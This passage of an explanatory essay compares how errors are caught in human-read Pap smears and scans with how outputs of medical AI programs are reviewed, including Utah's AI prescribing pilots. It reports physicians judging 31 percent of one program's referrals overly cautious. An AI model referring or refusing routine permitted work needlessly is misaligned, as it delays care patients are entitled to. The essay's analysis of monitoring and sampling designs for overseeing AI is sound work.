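Re-reading also cannot establish whether a particular woman's cancer resulted from a bad reader. If a good reader misses 10 of 100 abnormal slides and a weak one misses 20, about half of the weak reader's misses would have happened anyway, and nothing on the slide shows which half. Atherton argued similarly when he advised that a statutory public inquiry, which could compel people to testify, was unlikely to clarify how much harm the laboratory had done. He acknowledged that such an inquiry would give more assurance that witnesses were telling the truth.

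The affected women wanted that assurance. Some had learned of their misread smears at appointments they thought were routine, and the trust's panel judged that the time and effort given to these meetings fell below an acceptable standard. The health minister, Mike Nesbitt, refused an inquiry on 14 May 2026. He said that the key questions had been answered as far as possible, Armagh I reported. McGrath (2026), of the opposition SDLP, criticised the decision. In November the Northern Ireland Assembly debated a motion demanding an inquiry, and the Department of Health still had not committed to one, according to *McNulty calls for cervical screening inquiry* (O'Hare, 2026).

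## AI chooses what humans read again, 2018 to 2026

The look-backs in Kerry and Northern Ireland probably took more than a thousand hours each, because people had to reread every image or slide. A radiology department can now routinely have a program read its old scans, without waiting for something to go wrong, and ask a radiologist to look only at those where the program's findings differ from the report. AutoPap and PAPNET picked out slides and cells for people to reread in the 1990s, but neither compared its findings with a written report.

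### Finding reports that disagree with the program

In 2018 the FDA cleared a program from the company Aidoc that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. It was mainly used to alert radiologists to urgent scans. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence Tool as a Prospective Radiology Peer Reviewer* (Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI could also act as a peer reviewer for head scans by looking for bleeding that the radiologist had not reported.

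Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, describe how a busy trauma hospital in Melbourne did this:

1. The hospital collected 2,916 head scans from September and October 2019, together with their reports.
2. A language tool sorted the reports into those that mentioned bleeding and those that didn't. Staff had set it up using 1,091 other reports that people had sorted by hand.
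3. Aidoc's program examined the scans whose reports mentioned no bleeding.
4. A neuroradiologist looked at every scan on which the program found bleeding and decided whether the original report had missed it.
5. The hospital corrected the reports that were wrong and contacted patients who had not had another scan.

The program flagged 20 scans. Ten were false alarms, mostly caused by image artefacts, and one was unclear. In two more, the radiologist had described the bleeding in a separate report, and three showed blood that was normal after surgery. The radiologist had missed the bleeding in the other four. Two of those patients had later scans, which showed that the blood had gone. The other two had no later scan, and neither had suffered lasting harm.

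Zia and colleagues counted only the two misses without a later scan, which gives a rate of about 1 in 1,400. Counting all four gives about 1 in 730. A radiologist would have needed to re-read about that many randomly chosen scans to find one miss, compared with five of the scans the program flagged.

The hospital's real miss rate may be higher, because nobody re-read the scans for which neither the program nor the report indicated bleeding. In a separate test at the same hospital, the program caught 86 percent of haemorrhages overall but only 7 of 13 among outpatients.

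### How many false alarms for each miss

Other hospitals have tried the method on different scans. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* reports on Aidoc's software at 18 hospitals. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covers patients whose doctors suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* (2025) describes a search for the same clots in heart scans. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* covers many kinds of findings on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre.

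| Type of scan | Scans | Disagreements | Misses confirmed | False alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT, Melbourne | 2,916 | 20 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Head CT, 18 hospitals | 4,946 | 162 | 29 | about 3 |
| CT for suspected embolism | 3,316 | 95 | 60 | 0.03 |
| Heart CT | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Chest X-ray | 25,104 | 5,289 | 47 | 112 |

The disagreements in the second and third rows include scans where the report mentioned the condition but the AI did not flag it. Rereading these scans can reveal a radiologist's false positive but not a missed finding.

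The method worked best on the heart scans. Radiologists had missed 10 of the 22 clots that the study confirmed, presumably because they were concentrating on the heart. A reviewer had to look at only 17 scans to find the missed clots, and two of those had been selected only because the language tool misread their reports.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how common the condition is. About a fifth of the patients with a suspected embolism had one, so when a program found a clot, it was nearly always right. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* reports that at a British NHS trust, only 11.5 percent of disagreements about embolisms were real misses, or about eight false alarms for each miss. If the trust ran its program on CT scans in general, most patients would have had no clot. That share also varied by condition at the trust, from 5.6 percent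 of disagreements for rib fractures to 46 percent for emphysema.

Some patients are also harder for the program. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026) reports on 495 head scans of people who had just had a clot removed or treated. The program missed 4.1 percent of haemorrhages, while the routine reports missed 8.1 percent. But the program raised 46 false alarms. The reports had missed only 16 haemorrhages, so even if the program caught all 16, a hospital would reread about three clean scans for each miss.

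The program's findings differed from a fifth of the chest X-ray reports. Many reports used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease" without listing each finding, and the program counted the unlisted findings as omissions. An outside radiologist still reviewed all 5,289 discrepancies in under five hours, at about three seconds each. The review took around six minutes for each clinically relevant miss, compared with about four hours for each score of 3 or 4 under RADPEER.

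This efficiency depends on reviewing each disagreement in three seconds. At a minute each, the review would have taken 88 hours, or nearly two hours per miss. A radiologist who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may also dismiss a real miss. Nobody measured how often that happened, so reviewer sensitivity is as uncertain here as it was for random rescreening.

Showing radiologists the program's alerts while they read did not help at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, though it seems simpler because they could correct a miss before issuing the report. Researchers there tested Aidoc's program on nearly 10,000 head scans from 2021. Radiologists became less accurate at detecting bleeding and took longer to report the scans that showed it, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Comparing the program's results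 with a finished report at least preserves the radiologist's own opinion.

### Errors that raise no disagreement

A program trained to find bleeding can't detect a returning tumour that a radiologist overlooked, the kind of discrepancy Montreal neuroradiologists found when they re-read head scans blind. A hospital can add programs for other conditions, as the NHS trust did, but it will still find only the errors that one of those programs can detect. Random review isn't limited to particular conditions, because the second reader can notice any kind of error.

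The method also fails when the radiologist and the program miss the same thing, because the report and the program then agree and nobody looks at the scan again. In the study of 18 hospitals, a neuroradiologist reviewed only the disagreements. The published miss rates, 10.9 percent for the reports and 12.4 percent for the program, are shares of the 267 haemorrhages found by the report, the program or both, so they leave out any that both missed.

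The radiologists reported 238 haemorrhages, and the program caught 205 of them, or 86 percent. If it also caught 86 percent of the haemorrhages that the radiologists missed, the 29 it found would imply a total of about 34. By this rough estimate, both the radiologists and the program missed about five.

The figure of five is probably too low, because faint abnormalities are hard for both radiologists and the program to detect. Among patients with a suspected embolism, radiologists missed 60 clots, 46 of them in the smallest arterial branches that the study distinguished. The program missed 23, including 16 in those branches. In a 2026 study, *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, radiologists missed 17 clots, the program missed 7, and radiologists working with the program still missed two. To find out how many misses go unnoticed in ordinary use,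 a department would have to re-read some of the scans on which the radiologist's and the program's findings matched.

### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI program, Transpara, could identify which mammograms needed only one reader. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

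Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to ordinary double reading (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening rather than diagnosed between screenings as interval cancers, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). False alarms did not increase noticeably. In interim results, radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*).

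If readings fell by 44 percent from two per mammogram, the average was about 1.12, so roughly one mammogram in eight had two readers. Choosing which mammograms got a second reader explains the drop in readings, but it can't easily explain the extra cancers found. Women with a score of 10 had two readers, as they would have without AI, and everyone else had one instead of two. With equally skilled readers and nothing else changed, readers should have found slightly fewer cancers in the AI group.

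But the program also marked suspicious areas on the mammograms for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers worked on the trial. These marks probably account for much of the improvement. Knowing that a mammogram had the highest score may have helped too, since people find more cancers when they expect them to be common. The trial tested the program as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores.

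The rise in sensitivity also looks larger than the fall in missed cancers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Together with the two sensitivities, these rates imply about 1.55 interval cancers (those that appear before the next screening) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.78 without, a fall of about 12 percent that could be due to chance. The increase in cancers found at screening was therefore about six times the decrease in interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis, but some might never have caused harm. The European panel considers the benefit real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

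The scores are better at picking out cancers that radiologists find anyway. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara that MASAI used gave the top score to 87 percent of the cancers that screening found, but only 45 percent of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5 percent and left the second almost unchanged. Under the MASAI rule, mammograms from more than half of the interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two. Some of these cancers were presumably not visible at the time, so a second reader wouldn't have found them either.

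In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI program's result. If the program gave a high enough score, the case went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This is close to disagreement review, except that it happens before the woman gets her result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the three readings together did better than conventional screening.

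Re-reading a mammogram can't find a cancer that doesn't show on it, but a different test may. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial of women with negative mammograms whom an AI program judged to be at high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who didn't. Both groups had high AI scores, so the result supports giving these women an MRI but doesn't show how much better the program chose them than a simpler rule would have.

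In November 2026, England launched a £10 million trial of AI in breast screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### A gallery of cells from every Pap smear

The main American AI system for Pap smears is Hologic's Genius. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*, a May 2026 review, describes it as the only system of its kind that the FDA has cleared. Quest Diagnostics, a large laboratory company, is introducing it.

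The Genius system selects cells from each slide, but a person still reads every case. A scanner photographs the slide, which may hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells, and a neural network picks out those most likely to matter. The cytotechnologist sees up to 60 small images in five rows, beside an image of the whole slide. She must look through the entire gallery because the order of the images doesn't indicate which are most suspicious, according to Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024). If she is still unsure, she puts the glass slide under a microscope.

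FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes the trial behind the approval. At each of four laboratories, three teams read the same slides by microscope, with an older imaging system and with Genius, at least two weeks apart. A separate panel decided the correct diagnosis for all 1,994 slides. Teams using Genius classed 81.5 percent of the slides with high-grade SIL or cancer as at least high-grade, compared with 74.0 percent by microscope, but they also raised more false alarms.

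Nearly all of that gain came from one laboratory, where the figure rose from 54 percent by microscope to 84 percent with Genius. At another laboratory it fell from 87 to 77 percent. Without the laboratory that gained most, the totals are 80.1 percent by microscope and 80.7 percent with Genius. The teams also always used Genius last, so having already seen the slides may have helped them.

Most of the improvement was in grading. Calling a high-grade slide "low-grade" counted as a failure in those percentages, but the woman would still have had an abnormal report. Teams missed the abnormality entirely in 23 of 762 readings of high-grade slides with each method. Across all grades of abnormality, they called 8.3 percent of abnormal slides normal with Genius and 9.9 percent by microscope, a difference that could be due to chance.

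The stronger argument for Genius is speed. The FDA counts a Genius case as half a slide, so a cytotechnologist may read 200 cases a day, at about 2.4 minutes each. According to IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists, a British model estimated that reviewing and reporting a slide takes an average of 4.0 minutes with Genius and 12.9 by microscope. Rescans and technical faults reduce this saving slightly. CAP Today reports that one laboratory's scanner at first failed to produce an image for 21 of 909 slides.

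### The ten percent rule after AI

The federal rescreening rule still applies to negative slides read with Genius, because a cytotechnologist interprets them. Hologic instructs laboratories to keep up the quality control that CLIA requires, although it cites the regulation by an old section number. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) also requires laboratories to reassess users of semi-automated screening devices every three months in their first year, instead of every six.

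A second reader who sees the same gallery as the first will probably miss any abnormal cells the program left out, so what the second reader looks at matters more than it used to. The FDA lists this kind of error among the risks of the device. Re-reading the glass slide under a microscope could catch the error, but would take up some of the time that Genius saves.

CorePlus, a laboratory in Puerto Rico, rechecks every slide instead of only ten percent. *Implementing 100% quality control in a cervical cytology workflow* (Rivera Rolon, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cytotechnologist first reads each slide by microscope, then a supervisor or pathologist checks it using a gallery from another program, Techcyte SureView. In a test on 1,442 old slides, a pathologist using the gallery caught 82 percent of the abnormal ones and took just under two minutes a slide.

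In the earlier example of a laboratory with 49,000 negative slides, this would take about 1,500 hours a year. If the second reader recognised 27 percent of the misses, as in the AutoPap trial, she would find about 68 of the 250, or about one every 22 hours, compared with one every 60 hours for random rescreening and one every 28 for quick looks.

But nobody knows whether 27 percent is right for this system. The 82 percent comes from ordinary slides, not from a first reader's misses, and only two of the slides in the test showed high-grade SIL. Rivera Rolon and colleagues write that the full programme has improved accuracy, but they don't report how many misses it has found. Several of them have a financial interest in Techcyte.

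The largest trial of AI sorting took place in Hubei province, China, where a program examined smears from about 700,000 women in 2017 and 2018. Laboratory staff classified the slides that the program flagged as abnormal and gave the rest only a quick look (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*). To test the sorting, other cytologists fully read all the abnormal slides and a random tenth of the normal ones, without knowing the program's result.

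The cytologists judged 578 of the 63,811 slides in the random sample to be abnormal, or 0.9 percent. Most had ASCUS, and none had high-grade SIL. The cytologists also agreed that 32,169 of the slides the program had flagged were abnormal. The raw counts give the program a false negative rate of 578/(578+32,169), or 1.8 percent. But the sample included only a tenth of the slides the program had called normal, so the full number of missed abnormal slides should be about 5,780, which makes the rate about 15 percent.

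The same correction affects the comparison with human readers. Among the women whose biopsies showed moderate or severe precancer or cancer, cytologists had called 23 women's smears normal, and the program had called only one woman's smear normal. The program had flagged all 23, and cytologists read every slide it flagged. Its single miss came from the random tenth, so its full number of misses may be closer to ten, though one case is far too few for a reliable estimate.

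## What the record implies for checking AI outputs

In October 2026, a program from the company Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments to adults in Utah who had not seen a doctor. The state approved it with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). In the first stage, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). In the second, the program issues prescriptions to 500 patients by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

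Utah already had a pilot that used a program from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy receives it. They then review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

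Only the first stage of each pilot can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it. A physician who reviews a decision a day later can still call the patient back. Once physicians check only a sample, they will never see most of the wrong prescriptions, and the review mainly measures how often the program goes wrong and shows when that rate changes. It may also give the company a reason to be careful, as laboratories hoped random rescreening would give cytotechnologists.

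Measurement may be enough for acne, because Nolla's program can choose only from approved creams and other topical treatments and must turn away pregnant women and people with severe acne. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners and heart drugs, so an uncorrected error could do much more harm.

### How much a clean sample rules out

If reviewers check *n* outputs and find no serious errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. When the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent.

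| Outputs checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance that the sample includes an error that occurs once in 1,000 | Chance that it includes one that occurs once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% | 2% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | almost certain | 95% |

If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 outputs, the rate of such errors is probably below about 1 percent. That is useful to know about a new program, but a program that issues a million outputs a year with a 1 percent error rate makes 10,000 serious errors. If a particular error occurs once in 10,000 outputs, reviewers who check 1,000 will probably miss it, and they would need to check about 30,000 to be fairly sure of seeing it.

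The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise 70 percent, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 outputs with no errors found rises from 1 to 1.4 percent. If they recognise 27 percent, as the second readers did in the AutoPap trial, it rises to 3.7 percent.

The number of outputs reviewers check matters a good deal in Doctronic's second phase. The agreement requires physicians to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases. If each patient has one renewal and reviewers find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.3 percent with a full review and 3 percent with a 10 percent sample.

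Utah has since tightened the rule for leaving the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the whole pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medications must reach 250 before that group advances. If blood thinners made up 4 percent of renewals, the original 250 would have included about ten of them. Ten renewals without errors are compatible with an error rate as high as 26 percent, while 250 without errors lower that limit to 1.2 percent.

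The same page describes more demanding oversight of new prescriptions than ASCO AI in Oncology does. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. A pilot can advance only if the physicians and the program agree at least 95 percent of the time and the program has missed no "hard stops" (cases its rules require it to block or pass to a doctor). The last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10 percent of prescriptions, instead of a weekly sample.

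A record of no missed hard stops means little if few patients should have triggered one. If 5 percent of 300 patients are pregnant, have severe acne or should be turned away for some other reason, the program has only 15 chances to miss a hard stop. Even if it misses none, its true miss rate could be as high as 18 percent. The wrong denominator also distorted some published false negative rates for Pap smears.

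Sampling ordinary patients is a slow way to test such a rule. A tester could invent 300 patients who ought to trigger a hard stop and submit them all in a day. If all of them did trigger it, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to 1 percent for the kinds of patient the tester thought of. Utah has outside organisations stress-test the pilots' safeguards. Random review is still useful for checking the kinds of patient that testers didn't think of.

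### What 91 percent agreement means

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of the renewal pilot. Doctronic's program recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The program referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who judged 69 percent of these referrals appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

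Applied to 1,000 cases, these percentages give the following numbers.

| | Physician content to renew | Physician wanted more, or agreed with the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Program recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Program referred the case | 87 | 193 |

The first physician judged that 258 of the 1,000 patients needed more than a routine renewal. The program referred 193 of them (75 percent) and missed the rest, although physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals it recommended. Many of those misses may be harmless, because a doctor who asks for another laboratory result hasn't necessarily found an error.

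A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that one or the other approved the renewal 97 percent of the time. By that figure, only about 22 of the recommended renewals were doubtful, and the program referred about 90 percent of the cases it should have referred.

The second opinion could only raise the program's score, because the second physician saw only cases where the first had disagreed with the program. If the state also had a second physician check a random sample of the 655 renewals where the first had agreed, some of those might turn out to be wrong. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has started an independent review.

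About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When the program and a physician disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. These ratings are more informative than the agreement rate, since doctors often differ over small matters. But a physician was still approving every renewal, so the lack of serious incidents is evidence about the program and the physician together.

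Most members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal and that random sampling would begin only in the third phase. The American College of Physicians also objected that agreement rates alone do not establish that the program is safe to use independently. The College is right, because a program could agree with doctors 97 percent of the time and still make a dangerous mistake in one case out of a hundred.

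### Letting other programs raise the doubt

A reviewer who can't check every output needs a way to choose which ones to check. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used disagreement between programs. They trained five models to find bleeding in head CT scans and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared commercial program. The method doesn't require access to the commercial program's internal workings, and it works before anyone knows the right answer. The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans for which they knew the answer.

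| | Commercial program right | Commercial program wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

If radiologists reviewed every scan on which any model disagreed, they would look at 45 percent of the scans and cover 77 percent of the errors. A random sample of the same size would cover 45 percent of the errors, so this version of the flag covers 1.7 times as many. The 138 errors that all six models made mostly involved very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled blood. Such cases are hard for human readers too, so a radiologist might not have caught many of these errors.

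A stricter flag finds more errors per scan reviewed but catches fewer errors overall. When the commercial program reported no bleeding, Fang and colleagues advised radiologists to doubt it only if all five models disagreed with it. They compared the gain in accuracy with the share of false alarms at three rates of bleeding among patients. At 30 percent, roughly the rate in an emergency department, accuracy rose by 3.4 percent and 1.1 percent of results were false alarms. At 5 percent, as among outpatients, accuracy rose by 0.4 percent and 1.4 percent of results were false alarms. They concluded that the flag was worthwhile for negative results only at the highest rate.

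That standard is probably too strict for someone deciding what to review. Among outpatients, about 2 percent of the program's negative results were wrong, so a radiologist would have to review about 50 random ones to find an error. If the two percentages share a denominator, the flag produces three or four false alarms for each error it catches, so the radiologist would have to review only about a tenth as many results to find one. The bigger drawback is that the flag catches only about a fifth of the missed haemorrhages.

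The American College of Radiology has a registry called Assess-AI for monitoring imaging programs after hospitals start using them. According to the College, a language model extracts the diagnosis from each radiology report, and the registry compares it with the imaging program's output. Hospitals can then investigate mismatches. The comparison can cover far more cases than people could re-read, so a hospital can notice a change in performance without waiting for a small random sample to reveal it. Fornell notes in *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* that new scanners, new protocols or a different mix of patients can all affect how well a program works.

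But the registry measures agreement between the program and the radiologist, so it can't detect errors that both make. And if radiologists see the program's answer before they write their reports and tend to accept it, agreement will rise without accuracy improving. A small blinded sample would reveal both problems.

A hospital should also be careful when comparing its agreement rate with the national rate. The chart in the *Assess AI Report User Guide* shows the hospital's rate beside the national rate and its 95 percent confidence interval. That interval reflects how precisely the College has estimated the national rate. With enough cases it becomes very narrow, so many ordinary hospitals will fall outside it.

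### Spending 5,000 reviews

Suppose an organisation's AI system produces 100,000 outputs a month, 500 of them with a serious error. Its staff can review 5,000 outputs and recognise 70 percent of the errors they see, far better than the second readers of Pap smears or scans managed. By the yield formula, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 25 errors, and the staff would catch about 18.

Now suppose the organisation has a flag that picks out 4,000 outputs containing 60 percent of the errors. The staff review all of these and use the other 1,000 reviews to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs. The last column shows what happens if the flag is no better than chance.

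| | All 5,000 at random | Good flag plus 1,000 at random | Useless flag plus 1,000 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 4,000 flagged outputs | – | 300 | 20 |
| Errors caught there | – | 210 | 14 |
| Errors among the other 96,000 outputs | – | 200 | 480 |
| Errors in the random sample | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| Errors caught in the random sample | 18 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Total caught | 18 | about 211 | 18 |

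With the good flag, the same amount of checking catches 12 times as many errors as a purely random sample would. Checking guided by the useless flag catches only as many as the random sample, so the organisation has paid to build the flag and gained nothing.

The random part of the plan catches very few errors, but without it nobody would know that 200 errors lay outside the flagged group. Each error found among the 1,000 random outputs represents 96 in the whole unflagged group, or about 137 after allowing for errors that reviewers overlook. Finding one or two therefore suggests that the flag misses about 140 to 270 errors.

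One month's check gives only a rough estimate. If the staff find two errors, the number of unflagged errors that month could be anywhere from about 30 to 990. In 23 percent of months they will find none, and a manager who concluded that the flag had missed nothing would be badly wrong. After a year, the staff will have checked 12,000 unflagged outputs and found about 18 errors, which narrows the range to roughly 120 to 330 a month.

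A purely random sample gives a better estimate of the total number of errors. If it finds 18 errors, the estimate for all 100,000 outputs is between about 300 and 810. The plan with the good flag gives a range of about 330 to 1,290 if the random part finds two errors. An organisation that wants both to catch errors and to estimate their total could randomly choose 2,500 of the flagged outputs and 2,500 of the others. It would catch about 135 errors and estimate the total about as precisely as the purely random sample.

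All of these estimates require someone to record which group each output came from, as a laboratory must do when it mixes random and high-risk smears. They also require reviewers to be equally good at finding errors in both groups. If reviewers search flagged outputs carefully but recognise only 27 percent of the errors in unflagged ones, they will find an unflagged error about once every two months, and will estimate that the flag misses about 80 errors when it misses 200. Hiding the flag from reviewers would help, but it would also make them somewhat less alert when checking the outputs most likely to be wrong.

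Checking whether a flag works at all is much easier. With the good flag, reviewers find errors in about 5 percent of flagged outputs and 0.15 percent of the others, while with the useless flag they find errors in about 0.35 percent of both groups. One month of reviews is enough to tell the two flags apart.

Utah's renewal agreement similarly combines the monthly review of 5 to 10 percent of renewals with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the program referred to a physician. A language model also reviews every patient interaction for signs of trouble. Like rapid rescreening, this is a quick check of every case, and it finds only the errors that the second model can detect. If the two models were trained on similar material, they may miss the same errors.

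### One fault, many errors

Correcting a cytotechnologist's misread slide helps one woman, but a program that misreads a common dosage instruction may repeat the error for every patient with that instruction. A reviewer who finds one example can look for the cause, and the company can search its records for other cases. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to log every decision point, which should make this possible.

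Suppose the 500 errors in the example come from five faults that each affect 100 outputs. A random sample of 5,000 still catches only about 18 errors. But the chance that reviewers find at least one example of a given fault is 1 − 0.965¹⁰⁰, or 97 percent, so they will probably discover all five. If the staff trace each fault and find the other outputs it affected, they can correct most of the 500 errors. A Pap smear laboratory that caught 18 of 500 unrelated misses would have no way to find the other 482 without rereading more slides.

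Random review is therefore better at catching repeated errors than isolated ones. It is especially useful for faults that no flag was designed to detect. If the good flag misses a fault completely, an organisation that reviews only flagged outputs will never find it, while the 1,000 random checks have about an even chance of catching at least one of the fault's 100 examples in a month.

Repetition also makes the delay before discovery more important. With a 10 percent sample and reviewers who recognise 70 percent of errors, each faulty output has a 7 percent chance of exposing the fault. On average, reviewers will discover it on the fourteenth faulty output, and about one time in nine they will still not have found it after 30 faulty outputs. These numbers are the same whether the program makes the error daily or once a month. Giving fourteen people an unsuitable acne cream before finding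 the fault may be acceptable, but giving that many the wrong dose of a blood thinner is not.

The average holds only if reviewers examine the sample immediately. With a monthly audit, faulty outputs can continue for up to a month longer. Nolla's physicians could therefore catch a fault much sooner by reviewing the sample weekly instead of monthly, though they would measure the error rate about equally well. Utah requires a company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review, but that helps only after somebody has noticed harm.

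Not all AI errors repeat this consistently. Some depend on an unusual combination of details in one patient's history, and a language model may answer the same question differently on different days. If the errors are unrelated, the arithmetic is the same as for Pap smears. Reviewers can tell which situation they are in by checking whether the errors they find have a common cause.

### When the program changes

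A good reader of slides or scans is likely to still be good next month, but a company can replace a program overnight, and evidence about the old version may then be of little use in judging the new one. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, after physicians had judged many referrals overly cautious. That could spare patients a needless wait, but it could also lead the program to refer fewer of the patients who do need a doctor. The 91 percent agreement rate was measured before any such change.

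According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, has warned that once a health system has accepted a program, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than it faced at first. This risk is more pressing under Utah's agreement, which promises regular updates and has the company feed clinical results back into the program's training. The agreement's stages are based on patient numbers, so a thousand renewals with no errors found may come from several different versions of the program.

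If a regulator restarted the count after every significant change, a company that updates its program every month would never leave the first stage. The company could instead run the new version on thousands of old cases and have physicians review only those in which its decision differs from the old version's. This test takes less work and is possible only with software. If the two versions disagree on 2 percent of 10,000 cases, physicians have a manageable 200 to review.

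Re-running old cases can't reveal errors that both versions make, and it won't show how the new version performs on new patients. It is also a form of targeted review, so it can't replace the random sample. Physicians would do best to increase the random sample for a few weeks after a change, when a new fault is most likely, and then reduce it.

### Confident programs and trusting reviewers

The easiest way to flag cases for review is to use the program's own measure of uncertainty. Doctronic's program refers a case to a physician when the information conflicts or the case is too complex, and other systems can report a confidence level with each answer. This works only if confidence is lower when the answer is wrong. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine, the program may recommend a dangerous renewal with full confidence, because all the information it has about the patient looks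 normal.

Review guided by a misleading flag can catch fewer errors than random review. For example, the 4,000 outputs about which a system is least confident might contain only 2 percent of its serious errors, because its confidence is low on questions that are hard but harmless. Reviewers would then catch 7 errors among those outputs and 3 or 4 in the random sample, about 11 in total. They would have caught 18 if they had chosen all of their cases at random. Reviewers could also detect this problem by comparing the yields from flagged and unflagged outputs.

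Human reviewers usually see the AI's answer before they form an opinion, which can make them less likely to disagree with it. In radiology, second readers recorded far fewer major disagreements when they could see the first report. A physician who opens a finished recommendation and a tidy patient history is in much the same position as a second reader who has seen the first report, and may be more inclined to agree if the last hundred recommendations were fine.

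The Utah physicians also judged renewals on the information the program had gathered. If it never asked about dizziness, they had no answer to review. A second reader who sees only the cells a program selected from a Pap smear has the same problem. For a small part of the sample, a physician could take the patient's history again and decide on the renewal before seeing the program's recommendation. These reviews would take much longer per patient, but even 300 a year would show whether the quicker ones can be trusted.

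An organisation can measure its reviewers with less work by planting known errors among the outputs they check. A planted text or electronic prescription should be harder to recognise than a planted slide. With 100 planted errors in a batch of 5,000 reviews, the organisation would know what share of errors its reviewers catch to within about nine percentage points, using 2 percent of the reviewers' time. Planting would also make errors more common, which might help reviewers catch more of the real ones. The organisation should then keep planting errors, because reviewers may catch a smaller share once it stops.
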